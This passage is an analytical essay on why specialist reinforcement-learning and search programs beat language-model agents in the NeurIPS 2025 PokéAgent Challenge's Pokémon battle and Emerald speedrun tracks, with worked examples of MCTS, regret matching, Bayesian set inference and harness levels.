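# Language models against reinforcement learning and search in games of chance, hidden information and spatial planning

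## The question and the methods being compared

The PokéAgent Challenge was a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025. More than 100 teams entered programs that play Pokémon. One track consisted of battles in which each side hides much of its team from the other, and the other was a race through the opening of the adventure game Pokémon Emerald. Some programs chose their moves with a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and can answer a prompt with written reasoning and an action. The rest were specialists, built or trained only for Pokémon. Specialists won both tracks. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the tasks, which "require precise computation" (probability estimation, opponent modelling and spatial planning) "that current LLMs do not reliably perform from prompts alone".

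If the cause is a fixed limit of language models, each job that combines chance, rivals and geography will still need a purpose-built system. If the cause is training or the software around the model, a general model could take over much of that work after changes that developers already know how to make.

"Current" meant models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The organisers' sentence also says that specialists won and attributes this to LLMs' inability to do certain calculations reliably. The competition supports the result much better than the explanation, because a contest between whole systems does not isolate what any one part of them can compute.

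### Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program observes the state of a game, acts, and receives rewards, such as a point for winning. It learns by adjusting its policy, the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions, to increase its expected total reward.

A program can also learn from games that others have played. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes Metamon, a Pokémon system that began with records of human battles from the website Pokémon Showdown. The records show only what a spectator would see, which does not include either team in full, so the researchers reconstructed each player's view, using statistics about the teams people use to fill the gaps. They obtained about 950,000 sequences of play from 475,000 battles.

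Training has two parts. A critic learns Q(h, a), the reward to expect after action a, given the battle so far, h. An actor learns to choose. Plain imitation would push the actor equally towards every move a human made, good or bad, so Grigsby and colleagues also tried weighting each recorded move by its advantage:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − (average Q of the actions the actor would itself pick)

In one version, the actor learns from a move only if its advantage, A, is above zero. In another, the move's weight grows as exp(βA), where β controls how steeply it grows. Suppose the critic values a recorded move at 0.6 and the actor's own choices in that position average 0.5. The move's advantage is then 0.1, so the actor learns from it. A blunder valued at 0.3 in the same position is ignored in the first version and gets less weight in the second.

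Records of human games contain only what people have tried. Self-play adds new games to the training data by having the system play against itself or its earlier versions. With these games added, Metamon's estimated chance of beating a randomly drawn human opponent rose from 41–58% to 64–80%, depending on which of four generations of the game it played. During a battle, the trained policy picks one of nine actions based on the history so far, without looking ahead.

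### Monte Carlo tree search

*Beyond Games* (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023), a review of search guided by neural networks, explains that RL needs a lot of computation for training but almost none to choose a move, while Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) needs no training and does its computation at each move. MCTS does need a simulator, a version of the game's rules that a computer can run forward.

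The search grows a tree with the present position at its root and possible moves as branches. It repeats four steps until it has used up its budget. Selection starts at the root and picks a move at each position until it reaches the edge of the tree. Expansion adds one or more new positions there. Evaluation estimates how good a new position is, in the simplest form by playing random moves to the end of the game. Backup uses the result to update the visit count and win record of every move on the path back to the root.

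The selection step has to divide its time between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. A common rule picks the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c·√(ln N / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the share of simulations through move a that ended in a win, n(a) is the number of simulations through a, N is the total number for the position, and c sets how much the search favours moves it has tried less often. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Kemmerling and colleagues give 1/√2, about 0.71, as the best choice of c.

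Suppose a position has two moves and the search has run 25 simulations. Move A has won 12 of 20 and move B has won 2 of 5. A scores 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88 and B scores 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97, where the second term is larger for B because it has been tried less. The search therefore tries B next, despite its worse record. If B loses that simulation, its score falls to about 0.85 and the search tries A, now at 0.89. Over thousands of rounds, most simulations go to the moves that keep scoring well, and the program can then play the move it has tried most often.

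AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combined the two methods. A neural network estimates the value of each new position, replacing the random playouts. It also gives each move a prior probability P(a), which enters the selection rule as Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a)). The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, and its visit counts become the network's next training targets. The system plays both sides of its training games.

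Hidden information complicates search because the program cannot observe the full position. Foul Play, the search program that won one of the two battle formats in the PokéAgent Challenge, samples plausible versions of the opponent's team, weighted by likelihood, and searches from those.

### Equilibrium strategies

In some games, no single move is right. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who notices. A player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which chooses among several actions with set probabilities. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, define a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can expect to gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability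 one third. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, every reply to that mixture averages zero.

No opponent can beat the equilibrium strategy on average, but it can win less than other strategies against a weak opponent. One of Neller and Lanctot's practice opponents plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Always playing paper against it wins 40% of games and loses 30%, an average gain of 0.1 per game, while the equilibrium strategy still averages zero. Winning more than the equilibrium strategy does requires a model of the opponent, which can be wrong or exploited.

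Programs can find equilibria through a form of self-play called regret matching. After each game, a player works out how much better every other action would have done. If it played rock and lost to paper, paper would have drawn (regret 1) and scissors would have won (regret 2), so next time it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Regrets accumulate over successive games. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game do this, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, even though their current strategies may keep changing.

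Counterfactual regret minimisation extends the idea to games with a sequence of decisions and is the basis of the strongest poker programs. It requires enormous computation. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus used more than 15 million core-hours to reach superhuman play at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

### How a language model picks a move

An LLM that plays from a prompt does none of this explicitly. Software gives the model the position as text or as a picture of the screen. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a move, which the software reads and carries out. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use intermediate results it has already written down.

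The term "LLM reasoning" covers very different amounts of writing. On the untimed battle ladder that Karten and colleagues ran after the competition, GPT-5.2 produced about 4,270 tokens per turn, at a cost of seven cents, while DeepSeek V3 produced nine tokens, barely enough to name a move.

Kelly (2026) writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, evaluates millions of positions per second, whereas language models use pattern recognition and something like intuition to narrow the options, much as people do. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, bases this description partly on the models' displayed thoughts, which mention piece mobility and king safety. Those thoughts may not accurately describe how the models chose their moves.

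Language models can also be combined with search, so comparing the two is partly a comparison of ways to arrange the same components. *GLIDE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three small open models to propose reasoning steps and MCTS to decide which to pursue. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, this combination solved 54% of problems, compared with the 8% listed for step-by-step prompting without search.

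### Three capacities, stated so that one can test them

The organisers' list is easier to examine once each item names something a player must produce.

Probability estimation means giving a number for how likely an unseen or future event is. A poker player with four hearts after the fourth shared card has a 19.6% chance of completing the flush, because nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts. A tester can compare a model's estimate with the exact probability or with how often the event occurs.

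Opponent modelling means updating probability estimates based on what the opponent does. Suppose an opponent holds a strong hand half the time, bets 80% of strong hands and bluffs with 20% of weak ones. After a bet, the chance of a strong hand is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. A player that still estimates 50% has failed to update, even if it discusses the bet sensibly. In Pokémon, the player can infer the opponent's team as well as their habits, because certain creatures and moves tend to appear together. The player must then act on the new estimate, and a test that measures only wins cannot show whether a player estimated badly or made poor use of a good estimate.

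Spatial planning means finding a short path through a layout to a goal, using only legal steps. A tester can count how many steps a path wastes. Standard algorithms solve this problem exactly. A* (pronounced "A star") explores a map by always extending the route with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. It returns a shortest path if the estimate never exceeds the true distance.

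### How much help the model had

Most disagreements over what LLMs can do in games depend on the software around the models, usually called a harness or scaffold. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external system that controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and where state is stored. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced a public arena for games between models, uses the term more narrowly for the framework that connects a model to the game and enforces the rules.

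Help comes in degrees, and it is useful to number them.

| Level | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A prompt only | Chess from a text description of the position |
| 1 | A cleaned-up description of the state, and memory | A Pokémon battle rendered as structured text, with notes on earlier turns |
| 2 | Tools or rules that compute for it | A pathfinder that plans its walking route |
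| 3 | The chance to write its own program | Scripts that an LLM writes for each stage of Pokémon Emerald |
| 4 | Training on the game itself | A model fine-tuned on poker decisions |

Google's arena comes close to level 0 in chess. Its organisers, quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, describe the set-up as text inputs with "no tools, no move validation".

Authors who call a system a "pure" LLM player often mean different levels. Karten and colleagues compare the winning time in the Emerald race with that of "the best pure LLM harness approach", an entry by Anthony Sistilli. Sistilli says the entry read the walkable tiles from the game's memory and computed routes with A* to avoid relying on the model alone for spatial reasoning. This places the entry at level 2. In the same document, the prize for the best "pure LLM method" in battles goes to a team whose model chose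 moves by reasoning in words. Li and colleagues use "pure LLM agents" for poker systems in which a deterministic rule engine, written by expert players, classifies each situation for the model and narrows its options. ARC Prize (2025) uses the term much more strictly in its results for abstract grid puzzles, where GPT-4.5, which answers without a long chain of written reasoning, is a "Pure LLM" and models that reason at length are in a separate category.

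The term "pure LLM reasoning" is better kept for levels 0 and 1, where the model may have clear information and a memory but must do the working out itself. By that definition, the organisers' comparison of race times is weak evidence of whether LLMs can plan a path, because A* planned the routes for the LLM entry. The specialist entry that won the race also used an LLM to break the game into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained fast neural policies on the scripts' behaviour.

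### Four explanations for a gap

LLMs may fail at these games because their architecture cannot do the required computation. Nearly all LLMs are Transformers, which perform a bounded amount of calculation per token, so they have to work through a long exact calculation in written text, where one error can make everything after it wrong. This explanation would be more likely if the failures persisted despite clean inputs, practice at the game and unlimited time, especially if they got worse as the required calculation got longer. Metamon is evidence against the broadest form of this explanation. Its policies are Transformers with at most 200 million parameters, very few by LLM standards, and they have to infer the opponent's hidden team from memory, without search. This does not show whether a model can do as well by reasoning in words about a game it has never practised.

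Lack of training on a game would produce many of the same losses. Google's announcement gives this explanation, saying that LLMs play worse than dedicated engines because they weren't built to specialise in any game. The most informative test is to train a model on the game while keeping its architecture and harness fixed. A large gain would suggest that lack of training explains the losses, as would a pattern in which models do well at familiar games and badly at new ones with equally simple rules. Improvement from one model generation to the next in the same harness is weaker evidence, because developers change many things at once, but it does show that the older model's score was not a ceiling for LLMs.

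Reading about a game is a poor substitute for such practice. Models that can explain pot odds and bluffing ranges still play poker badly. Li and colleagues suspect a "decision-binding problem", in which a model has learned the principles but applies the wrong one to the decision at hand. Small games with a known perfect strategy make this kind of failure easier to diagnose. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that leading LLMs remain unreliable even in simple two-player games with no chance or hidden information, and tests whether the trouble lies in recalling memorised strategies or in reasoning about the current position. If that unreliability is general, part of the gap in Pokémon is unrelated to probabilities or opponents.

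Another possible cause is the harness, which can omit or garble information the model needs. Harnesses do matter elsewhere. In a mobile app programming test cited by *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks in one harness and six in another. With so few tasks solved, the sixfold ratio is unreliable, though the direction of the difference is plausible.

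The kind of help that closes a gap matters more than the size of the improvement. If a model plays much better once it gets a legible account of the position and a place to keep notes, the old harness caused the poor play. If it improves only when a pathfinder or an odds calculator does the work, the harness is doing something the model could not do, and the result supports one of the first two explanations. Poker's rule engine doesn't fit neatly into either case, because it both describes the situation and evaluates it.

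Finally, the contest may penalise slow thinking. Standard battles in the PokéAgent Challenge gave players 60 to 90 seconds on the clock, and Karten and colleagues acknowledge that LLM agents often fell back on cruder methods when time ran short, or lost on time. They have since added a separate ladder with nearly unlimited time. In the Emerald race, the game kept running while the model thought, and the entry that finished in the fewest actions came fifth on time. If a performance gap shrinks when players have unlimited time, or when scoring counts actions instead of minutes, speed explains at least part of it, but a gap that stays the same size with unlimited time must have another cause. Extra time is a fair test only if the model uses it, since a model that answers in nine tokens would play no better with an hour per move.

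## Pokémon battles against opponents with hidden teams

A Pokémon battle requires two of the three capacities on the organisers' list, probability estimation and opponent modelling. It has no map, so it doesn't require spatial planning. Each player brings a team of six creatures and keeps one on the field. Every turn, both players choose an action without seeing the other's choice. Each has about nine options: the active creature's four moves and a switch to any of the five in reserve. The game then carries out switches first and attacks mostly in order of speed. A player loses when all six of their creatures have fainted. Battles last roughly 20 to 100 turns.

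Almost every attack involves chance. An attack can do any of 16 equally likely amounts of damage, from 85% to 100% of a calculated maximum, and about one in twenty is a critical hit, which does more damage. Some attacks can also miss or have side effects, such as paralysing the target.

Most of the hidden information is in the teams. Before the battle, players choose each creature's moves, held item, ability and distribution of stat points, and the opponent learns these only as they come into play. Karten and colleagues estimate that the rules of the ninth generation of games (Gen 9) allow up to about 10^215 legal teams. Counting only the options that players above about median skill use at least 1% of the time reduces the number to about 10^38. That is still too many to list, but usage statistics make some guesses about an opponent's team much better than others.

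### The Battling Track

The organisers ran the Battling Track on their own copy of Pokémon Showdown, with two rulesets, Gen 1 OU and Gen 9 OU. OU, short for "OverUsed", is a standard format in which each side has one creature on the field. Teams practised against each other and the organisers' agents from July to October 2025. A two-week qualifying round then filled eight places in each ruleset. Two went to the teams with the highest Elo ratings, and six went to the next best teams on a rating the organisers trusted more. That second rating required at least 250 battles. In the knockout finals, the first team to win 50 battles advanced.

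PA-Agent won the Gen 1 final 50–28 against 4thLesson, and Foul Play, a search program, won the Gen 9 final 50–14 against a team called Q. Teams that extended the organisers' RL agents took 13 of the 16 qualifying places. Foul Play took two, one in each ruleset, and Porygon2AI took the remaining place with an independent RL system. No language model qualified.

The 13 places are not 13 separate demonstrations that RL beats LLMs, because many entrants improved on strong, already trained RL agents that the organisers had released. The organisers had also released an LLM agent, but entrants using an LLM had to pay for each battle. At the $1.25 per game that GPT-5.2 later cost on the organisers' untimed ladder, 250 battles would cost about $310.

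PA-Agent's developers retrained a Metamon-style policy over six rounds, cutting the share of human games from 100% to 10%. They also tested candidate teams against more than 50 others and kept those that won over 60% of the time. Some of PA-Agent's winning margin may therefore come from team selection. The organisers' explanation concerns calculation during play and does not account for team selection.

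### How Foul Play chooses a move

*Foul Play* (Mariglia, 2025) describes a program that first works out what the opponent might have. For each opposing creature, it keeps a list of possible sets (combinations of moves, item, ability and stats) drawn from public data, and removes those that events in the battle rule out. A creature that takes damage from hazards (traps on the field) when it switches in can't be holding Heavy-Duty Boots, which protect against them. One that uses a status move, which does no direct damage, can't be holding an Assault Vest, which forbids such moves. The order in which two creatures act limits the opponent's possible speed, and the damage from each hit narrows down its other stats.

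To choose an action, Foul Play samples several complete versions of the battle from the remaining sets, searches from each one in parallel and combines the results.

A worked example shows what such inference is worth. All its numbers are invented. Suppose usage data give a creature a 50% chance of holding Heavy-Duty Boots, 25% an Assault Vest, which also makes it much tougher against "special" attacks, and 25% a Rocky Helmet, which hurts attackers that touch it. The creature switches in and takes hazard damage. That is impossible with the boots and certain with either other item, so Bayes' rule gives

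P(vest | hazard damage) = 0.25 × 1 / (0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.50

On the next turn the creature attacks. With the vest it had to, if it stayed in. With the helmet, suppose that this opponent would have used a status move half the time. Then

P(vest | hazard damage, attack) = 0.50 × 1 / (0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The player now has two ways to knock the creature out. A special attack never misses and works unless the creature has the vest. A physical attack works whatever the creature holds, but hits only 70% of the time. Based on the original usage figures, the special attack is better, with a 75% chance of a knockout. After both observations, that chance falls to 33%, and the physical attack is better. A player that failed to update would still choose the special attack and reduce its chance of a knockout by 37 percentage points.

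Foul Play would make the right decision from the hazard damage alone. About half of its sampled battles would contain the vest and half the helmet, so the special attack would average 50% and the physical attack 70%. The further step to 67% depends on an estimate of how this opponent tends to play. The method Mariglia describes, eliminating impossible sets and sampling from the rest, doesn't require that estimate.

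Mariglia considers predicting sets at least as important as the search. The program's results fit that view, since its GXE against human players is 88% in Gen 9 random battles, where the website deals out teams from a short list of possible sets, and 80% in Gen 9 OU, where players build their own. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two formats have different player pools, and *An Intro to Pokémon AI for Researchers*, by the PokéAgent Challenge organisers, says that comparing ratings across formats is usually unfair.

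**Simultaneous moves.** Foul Play once used a search called expectiminimax, in which the opponent replies after seeing the program's move. That is too pessimistic for a game in which both sides commit at once. Take a position with these invented chances of winning:

| | Opponent stays in | Opponent switches |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Attack B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If the opponent could see the choice first, A would be worth 0.3 and B 0.4, so the search would always play B. A player who instead picks A three times in eight and B the rest of the time wins 55% of the time whatever the opponent does.

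Foul Play now uses MCTS with the selection rule Decoupled Upper Confidence Bound applied to Trees (DUCT). At each position, the search keeps a separate table of results and visit counts for each player's actions, without recording what the opponent chose on the same turn. It picks each player's action by applying the ordinary MCTS selection rule to that player's table alone. It then combines the two actions, draws one of the possible outcomes according to its probability, and later updates both tables with the result.

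With 16 damage values and a possible critical hit, one attack can have 32 results, and two attacks in the same turn can have 1,024 combinations. Foul Play groups these by whether the target faints. In Mariglia's example, the target has 191 health points left, and 12 of the 16 damage values would knock it out, while the other four are 184, 186, 188 and 190. The search therefore follows two branches, a knockout with probability 75% and a hit for 187, the average of the other four values, with probability 25%. Using the average makes little difference, since a Pokémon left with one health point is usually in much the same position as one left with seven.

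These savings let the search look 10 or more turns ahead along promising lines of play and only two or three along poor ones. Expectiminimax could not search much beyond five turns. A handwritten scoring function evaluates the positions where the search stops.

### How much precision does winning take?

DUCT has a known flaw that can lead it to settle on a mixture of moves a clever opponent could exploit, because each player's table ignores the other's choices. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) measured how much this matters in VGC, the official doubles format, where each side has two creatures on the field. Yu's program calculates an approximate equilibrium at each decision by counterfactual regret minimisation. Yu replaced that calculation with DUCT, kept the same neural network, and gave DUCT ten times as many iterations. The two versions were about even over 2,048 games, with 51.7% for DUCT.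 Yu then tested each version against an opponent that could see its strategy and the hidden information. This opponent beat DUCT 83.6% of the time and the equilibrium version 49.6%.

No entrant in the PokéAgent Challenge had such inside knowledge, and the agents' policies stayed fixed during evaluation, so they could not learn an opponent's habits from one battle to the next. Foul Play won its final with a method that Yu's test suggests is easy to exploit. It needed good estimates of the opponent's team and a lot of look-ahead.

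Yu's program also depended on look-ahead. Without search, its policy network lost to a simple program that looks one turn ahead and counts material. The simple program won 71% of games across all the networks Yu trained. Giving the network a summary of the estimates of the opponent's hidden stats added 8 to 12 percentage points. A version with much deeper search beat the standard one 59.6% of the time but did no better against people. The two versions together won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches on the human ladder, with a GXE of 72–74%. Those matches used open team sheets, which reveal everything about a team except its stat points, so the program had an easier inference problem than Foul Play does.

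### Playing well without looking ahead

Metamon, the RL system that learned from reconstructed human battles, shows that explicit search is not essential. By the launch of the public benchmark, its training data had grown to more than 20 million battles, most of them between its own agents. The added data helped in Gen 9 OU, a ruleset the original version didn't cover. Karten and colleagues report that the best public Metamon agent of July 2025 had a GXE of 50% against humans in that ruleset, the best one that played in the competition had 64%, and the December 2025 version, which has 142 million parameters, had 71%. In Gen 1 OU, the December version reached 82%. By comparison, twelve of the top fourteen players on Pokémon Showdown's Gen 9 OU ladder in June 2026 had a GXE between 83% and 90%.

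Metamon must therefore do a good deal of estimation in a single pass through its network. It doesn't output an explicit probability that an opponent holds an Assault Vest, and nobody has shown that its internal estimates are accurate, but it plays as if it had useful ones. PA-Agent, built on the same framework, also lost only narrowly to Foul Play in the Gen 9 semi-final. Yu's network, which was weak without search, had only 5.4 million parameters and far less training. A large policy may be able to learn during training much of what a search computes during play.

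But RL agents depend on what they practised. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for the doubles format on 1, 4, 16 or 64 teams. When both sides used the one team that every agent had trained on, the agent trained only on that team beat the 64-team agent 70% of the time. On 72 teams that neither had seen, the 64-team agent won 67% of the time. The researchers also trained new agents purely to beat the best agent for each number of training teams. In almost every case, the new agent ended up winning nearly all its games.

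In games against people, the best one-team agent won all five against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and at least one against Aaron Traylor, who has played several times at the World Championships. But Angliss and colleagues report that strong players could beat it after adapting over enough consecutive games. They call this evidence anecdotal, since it comes from a handful of games. Still, it shows that "opponent modelling" covers two skills, inferring an opponent's team and learning that opponent's habits over a series of battles. Foul Play does the first, and Metamon behaves as if it does. Neither does the second, which the human testers did and the competition did not require.

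### Language models in battle

The first well-known LLM player was PokéLLMon, which won 48.57% of 105 battles on the human ladder. Hu, Huang and Liu (2024) described this as "human parity" in *PokeLLMon*. But Grigsby and colleagues point out that the website matches players with others of similar rating, so nearly everyone who isn't very weak wins about half the time. GXE corrects for this matching, but Hu, Huang and Liu did not report it.

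*PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) placed an LLM inside a search instead. The LLM proposes a few actions and guesses the opponent's likely replies. Software estimates the result of each pair of actions, and the LLM scores the resulting positions. The program then picks the action with the best worst case. Prompts also include damage calculations and statistics about the sets people use. This is level 2 help, since software does the arithmetic and organises the look-ahead. The selection rule treats the opponent as replying to a move already made, a flaw that Mariglia removed from Foul Play.

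With GPT-4o, PokéChamp won 76% of games against the best earlier LLM player and 84% against the strongest rule-based player. The harness mattered more than the model in one comparison, where PokéChamp running on Llama 3.1, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, beat PokéLLMon running on GPT-4o in 64% of games. PokéChamp's projected Elo on the human Gen 9 OU ladder was 1300–1500, which would place it between the top 30% and the top 10% of players. Foul Play peaked at 1879 on that ladder, but a peak rating overstates a program's usual strength, and GPT-4o is an old model.

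Small models with little help do very badly. Angliss and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a text description of the battle and a list of legal actions (level 1), and it ranked tenth of eleven players in three of their four settings. In the one-team setting of an earlier version of the tests (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the LLM beat random play 62–38, lost 12–88 to a program that always uses its most powerful move, and lost 9–91 to a set of simple rules. The rules use no search and only rough estimates, so a lack of precise calculation can't explain such a heavy loss. The researchers say they made little effort to build a strong LLM player.

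#### Giving the model exact damage figures

If LLMs lose because they calculate badly, doing the calculation for them should help a lot. *Porimon* (Zhuo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by comparing two versions of a GPT-5.6 Luna player in Gen 8 random battles. One had basic information about creatures, moves and types. The other also had abilities, held items and each available move's exact damage range, computed with a standard calculator.

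The version with the extra information clearly won a direct match of 500 battles. In a wider tournament, its estimated advantage was equivalent to winning about 52% of games, which could be due to chance. The complete Porimon design, which also stored lessons from past battles, won about 55% of its battles against a PokéLLMon-style player, but Zhuo and colleagues could not show that the stored lessons helped.

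This is evidence that damage arithmetic isn't the main obstacle, at least for this model. But the researchers turned off the model's reasoning to save money, and a model that answers immediately may be unable to make much use of a range of damage values. They also tested Porimon only against other LLM players and a rule-based player, so it is unknown whether it came any closer to the strength of Metamon or Foul Play.

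#### Scores from different pools

Karten and colleagues report large differences among LLMs in the PokéAgent tests. Gemma3-1B, a very small open model, had a GXE of 29% from direct prompting and 53% with the PokéChamp harness. Gemini 3 Flash reached 71% from direct prompting, which estimates its chance of beating a random member of a group of LLM players. This figure is not comparable to the 71% of Metamon's December 2025 agent, which estimates that agent's chance of beating a random human on the Gen 9 ladder.

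The paper is also unclear about how much help Gemini had. Its discussion of the 71% figure describes direct prompting without a harness, but according to its description of the baselines, every LLM used one. The result may therefore belong at level 1 or level 2.

Gemma's 24-point rise shows that a harness can make a poor player much better, but not that the model has learned to estimate or plan, because the harness can look ahead for it. A useful control would run the same search with a crude scoring rule in place of the LLM. If that performed nearly as well, the search would account for most of the gain.

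#### Thinking too long

Karten and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning during battles. They describe "panic behavior" in weaker models, which made more mistakes after a small one and lost games they could still have saved. Qwen models got stuck repeating calculations. In one battle, Qwen-3-14B repeatedly worked through damage ranges and type match-ups, while its opponent, Gemma-3-12B, gave a short assessment and moved. Qwen models sometimes got stuck checking whether water beats fire, a basic rule of the game.

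In a loop like that, the model has already found the answer but keeps checking it. It needs better control of its own reasoning, or a harness that cuts it off, rather than better arithmetic. These observations come from selected games, however, without counts of how often each failure occurred or how many defeats it caused.

The competition's time limit made such failures worse. The organisers opened their untimed ladder, called Extended Timer, only after the competition, so it is unclear whether the LLMs that failed to qualify did so because they made bad decisions or because they took too long to decide.

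In March 2026, Karten and colleagues ranked 14 LLMs on that ladder in Gen 9 OU. The numbers of games below are estimates based on each model's total cost and cost per game.

| Rank by GXE | Model | Output tokens per turn | Games (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 | 134 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 4,270 | 130 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Flash | 76 | 45 |
| 4 | GLM-5 | 960 | 116 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 115 | 41 |
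| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 137 | 216 |
| 7 | Grok-3 Mini | 1,262 | 147 |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 132 | 169 |
| 9 | Grok-3 | 9 | 186 |
| 10 | MiniMax M2.5 | 6,218 | 11 |
| 11 | Hermes 4 405B | 91 | 129 |
| 12 | DeepSeek V3 | 9 | 201 |
| 13 | Kimi K2.5 | 4,510 | 18 |
| 14 | Qwen3.5 Plus | 8 | 182 |

The three models that wrote almost nothing finished ninth, twelfth and last, but among the rest there was no clear link between writing more and placing higher. The winner averaged 54 tokens a turn, though that count may leave out reasoning that the provider hides. Two of the three models that wrote the most came tenth and thirteenth, but they played so few games that their places mean little. Over 11 games, a player's win rate can easily be 30 percentage points above or below its long-run average.

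The ranking covers only LLMs, so it doesn't show how much of their gap to Metamon or Foul Play disappears when time isn't a constraint. Testing the organisers' explanation requires that comparison. Their live leaderboard allows it in principle, since the RL agents remain available as opponents. The March ranking also predates GPT-5.6 Luna and other newer models, so it doesn't establish the limit of what LLMs can now do in battle.

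### Is battling a separate skill?

If Pokémon depends on abilities that LLMs lack, models that do well on standard benchmarks should not necessarily do well in battle. Karten and colleagues checked this with BenchPress, a table of scores for 83 models on 49 benchmarks. These scores tend to rise and fall together, so two underlying dimensions account for more than 90% of their variation. Among the 16 models that also had battle ratings, the same two dimensions accounted for only 27% of the variation in those ratings. The average correlation between battle ratings and a benchmark, ignoring sign, was 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. The researchers conclude that battling is "nearly orthogonal" to standard benchmarks, meaning almost unrelated.

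That conclusion is too strong, because the results fit a moderate link between battling and general ability at least as well as they fit a separate skill. A correlation of 0.45 is moderate, and if battling had no relation to the benchmarks, 16 models would give an average of only about 0.2. With so few models, a measured 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The highest of 49 correlations will tend to be too high by luck. Errors in the battle ratings have the opposite effect, making any real relationship look weaker, and some of the models on the untimed ladder had played fewer than 20 games.

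## Playing Pokémon Emerald to the first gym

The Speedrunning Track of the PokéAgent Challenge tests spatial planning, which battles leave out. A program starts a new game of Pokémon Emerald in Littleroot Town and has to defeat Roxanne, the leader of the first gym, as fast as it can. The organisers split the route into 15 milestones. To reach them, the program has to return to earlier areas, choose between branching paths and win battles.

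Karten and colleagues ranked entries by milestones reached, then by clock time, and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program takes one action each time it sends button presses to the game, so a whole walk sent at once may count as a single action.

The game keeps running while the program chooses its next action, and on this track every second counts against it. The game itself has no penalty for waiting, which is why Kondhalkar (2025), in *PokéAgent Challenge (NeurIPS 2025)*, a project note from the University of Hamburg, expected Pokémon to suit slow LLMs.

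Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished. The table compares four of them with human players.

| Player | Method | Time | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | Speedrunner | 18 min | – |
| Heatz | LLM-written scripts, then RL | 40:13 | 1,608 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | RL | 1:14:43 | – |
| Average human | – | 1:22:05 | – |
| Anthonys | LLM with a pathfinder | 1:29:17 | – |
| Deepest | LLM with a pathfinder | 2:04:29 | 649 |

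The teams in fourth and sixth place also used LLMs in a harness. The order of finish fits the organisers' conclusion about specialists, but the gaps between finishing times fit it less neatly. Hamburg, which used only RL, beat the best LLM entry by less than 15 minutes but lost by more than 34 minutes to Heatz, which used both an LLM and RL.

Deepest finished more than 80 minutes behind Heatz despite taking 60% fewer actions, because it took about 11.5 seconds per action and Heatz took about 1.5. Part of the difference in action counts may come from how the organisers count, since a pathfinder can supply a long walk at once. Even so, slow decisions account for most of the time gap.

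### Scripts from an LLM, speed from RL

RL has trouble with a task like this because the rewards are far apart. A program that presses random buttons will almost never reach Roxanne, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Junik Bae, who entered as Heatz, solved this with a method called Scripted Policy Distillation, in which an LLM writes programs that can already complete the route and RL makes them faster.

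The LLM first breaks the route into subgoals. For each one, it writes a success test, which is code that checks the game state and returns True when the subgoal is complete. For example, the test for leaving the starting town could check whether the player's location has changed to the next route.

For each subgoal, the LLM then writes a scripted policy, a program that turns the game state into button presses. The script runs until the test returns True or time runs out. After a failure, the LLM reads a short log of what happened and rewrites either the script or the subgoal. Scripts can also query Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads both images and text, about the screen when the state data lack something they need.

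Once all the scripts work reliably, a deep Q-network learns to imitate them. This neural network estimates Q for each available action. Successful runs by the scripts fill its memory of training examples before it starts to play. During play, it takes the script's action with a probability that falls from 10% to zero over training, and otherwise follows its own policy. RL therefore starts from behaviour that already reaches the goal and only has to improve on it. The trained network found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary trainer battles and got through menus faster, none of which was written into the scripts.

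The winner therefore combined an LLM with RL. The LLM worked out what to do, in what order and how, and sometimes wrote its own search routine to find short paths. It did this in advance, as a programmer (level 3 help), so its slow thinking did not add to the race time. Timing the finished scripts without RL would show how much RL added, but Heatz doesn't report that time.

Hamburg's entry is a cleaner example of RL. The team trained a network with a memory using recurrent proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The network received a small greyscale image of the screen, the player's exact coordinates, the name of the current area and a list of 38 yes-or-no entries for milestones and places already reached. The list recorded progress and indicated the next goal.

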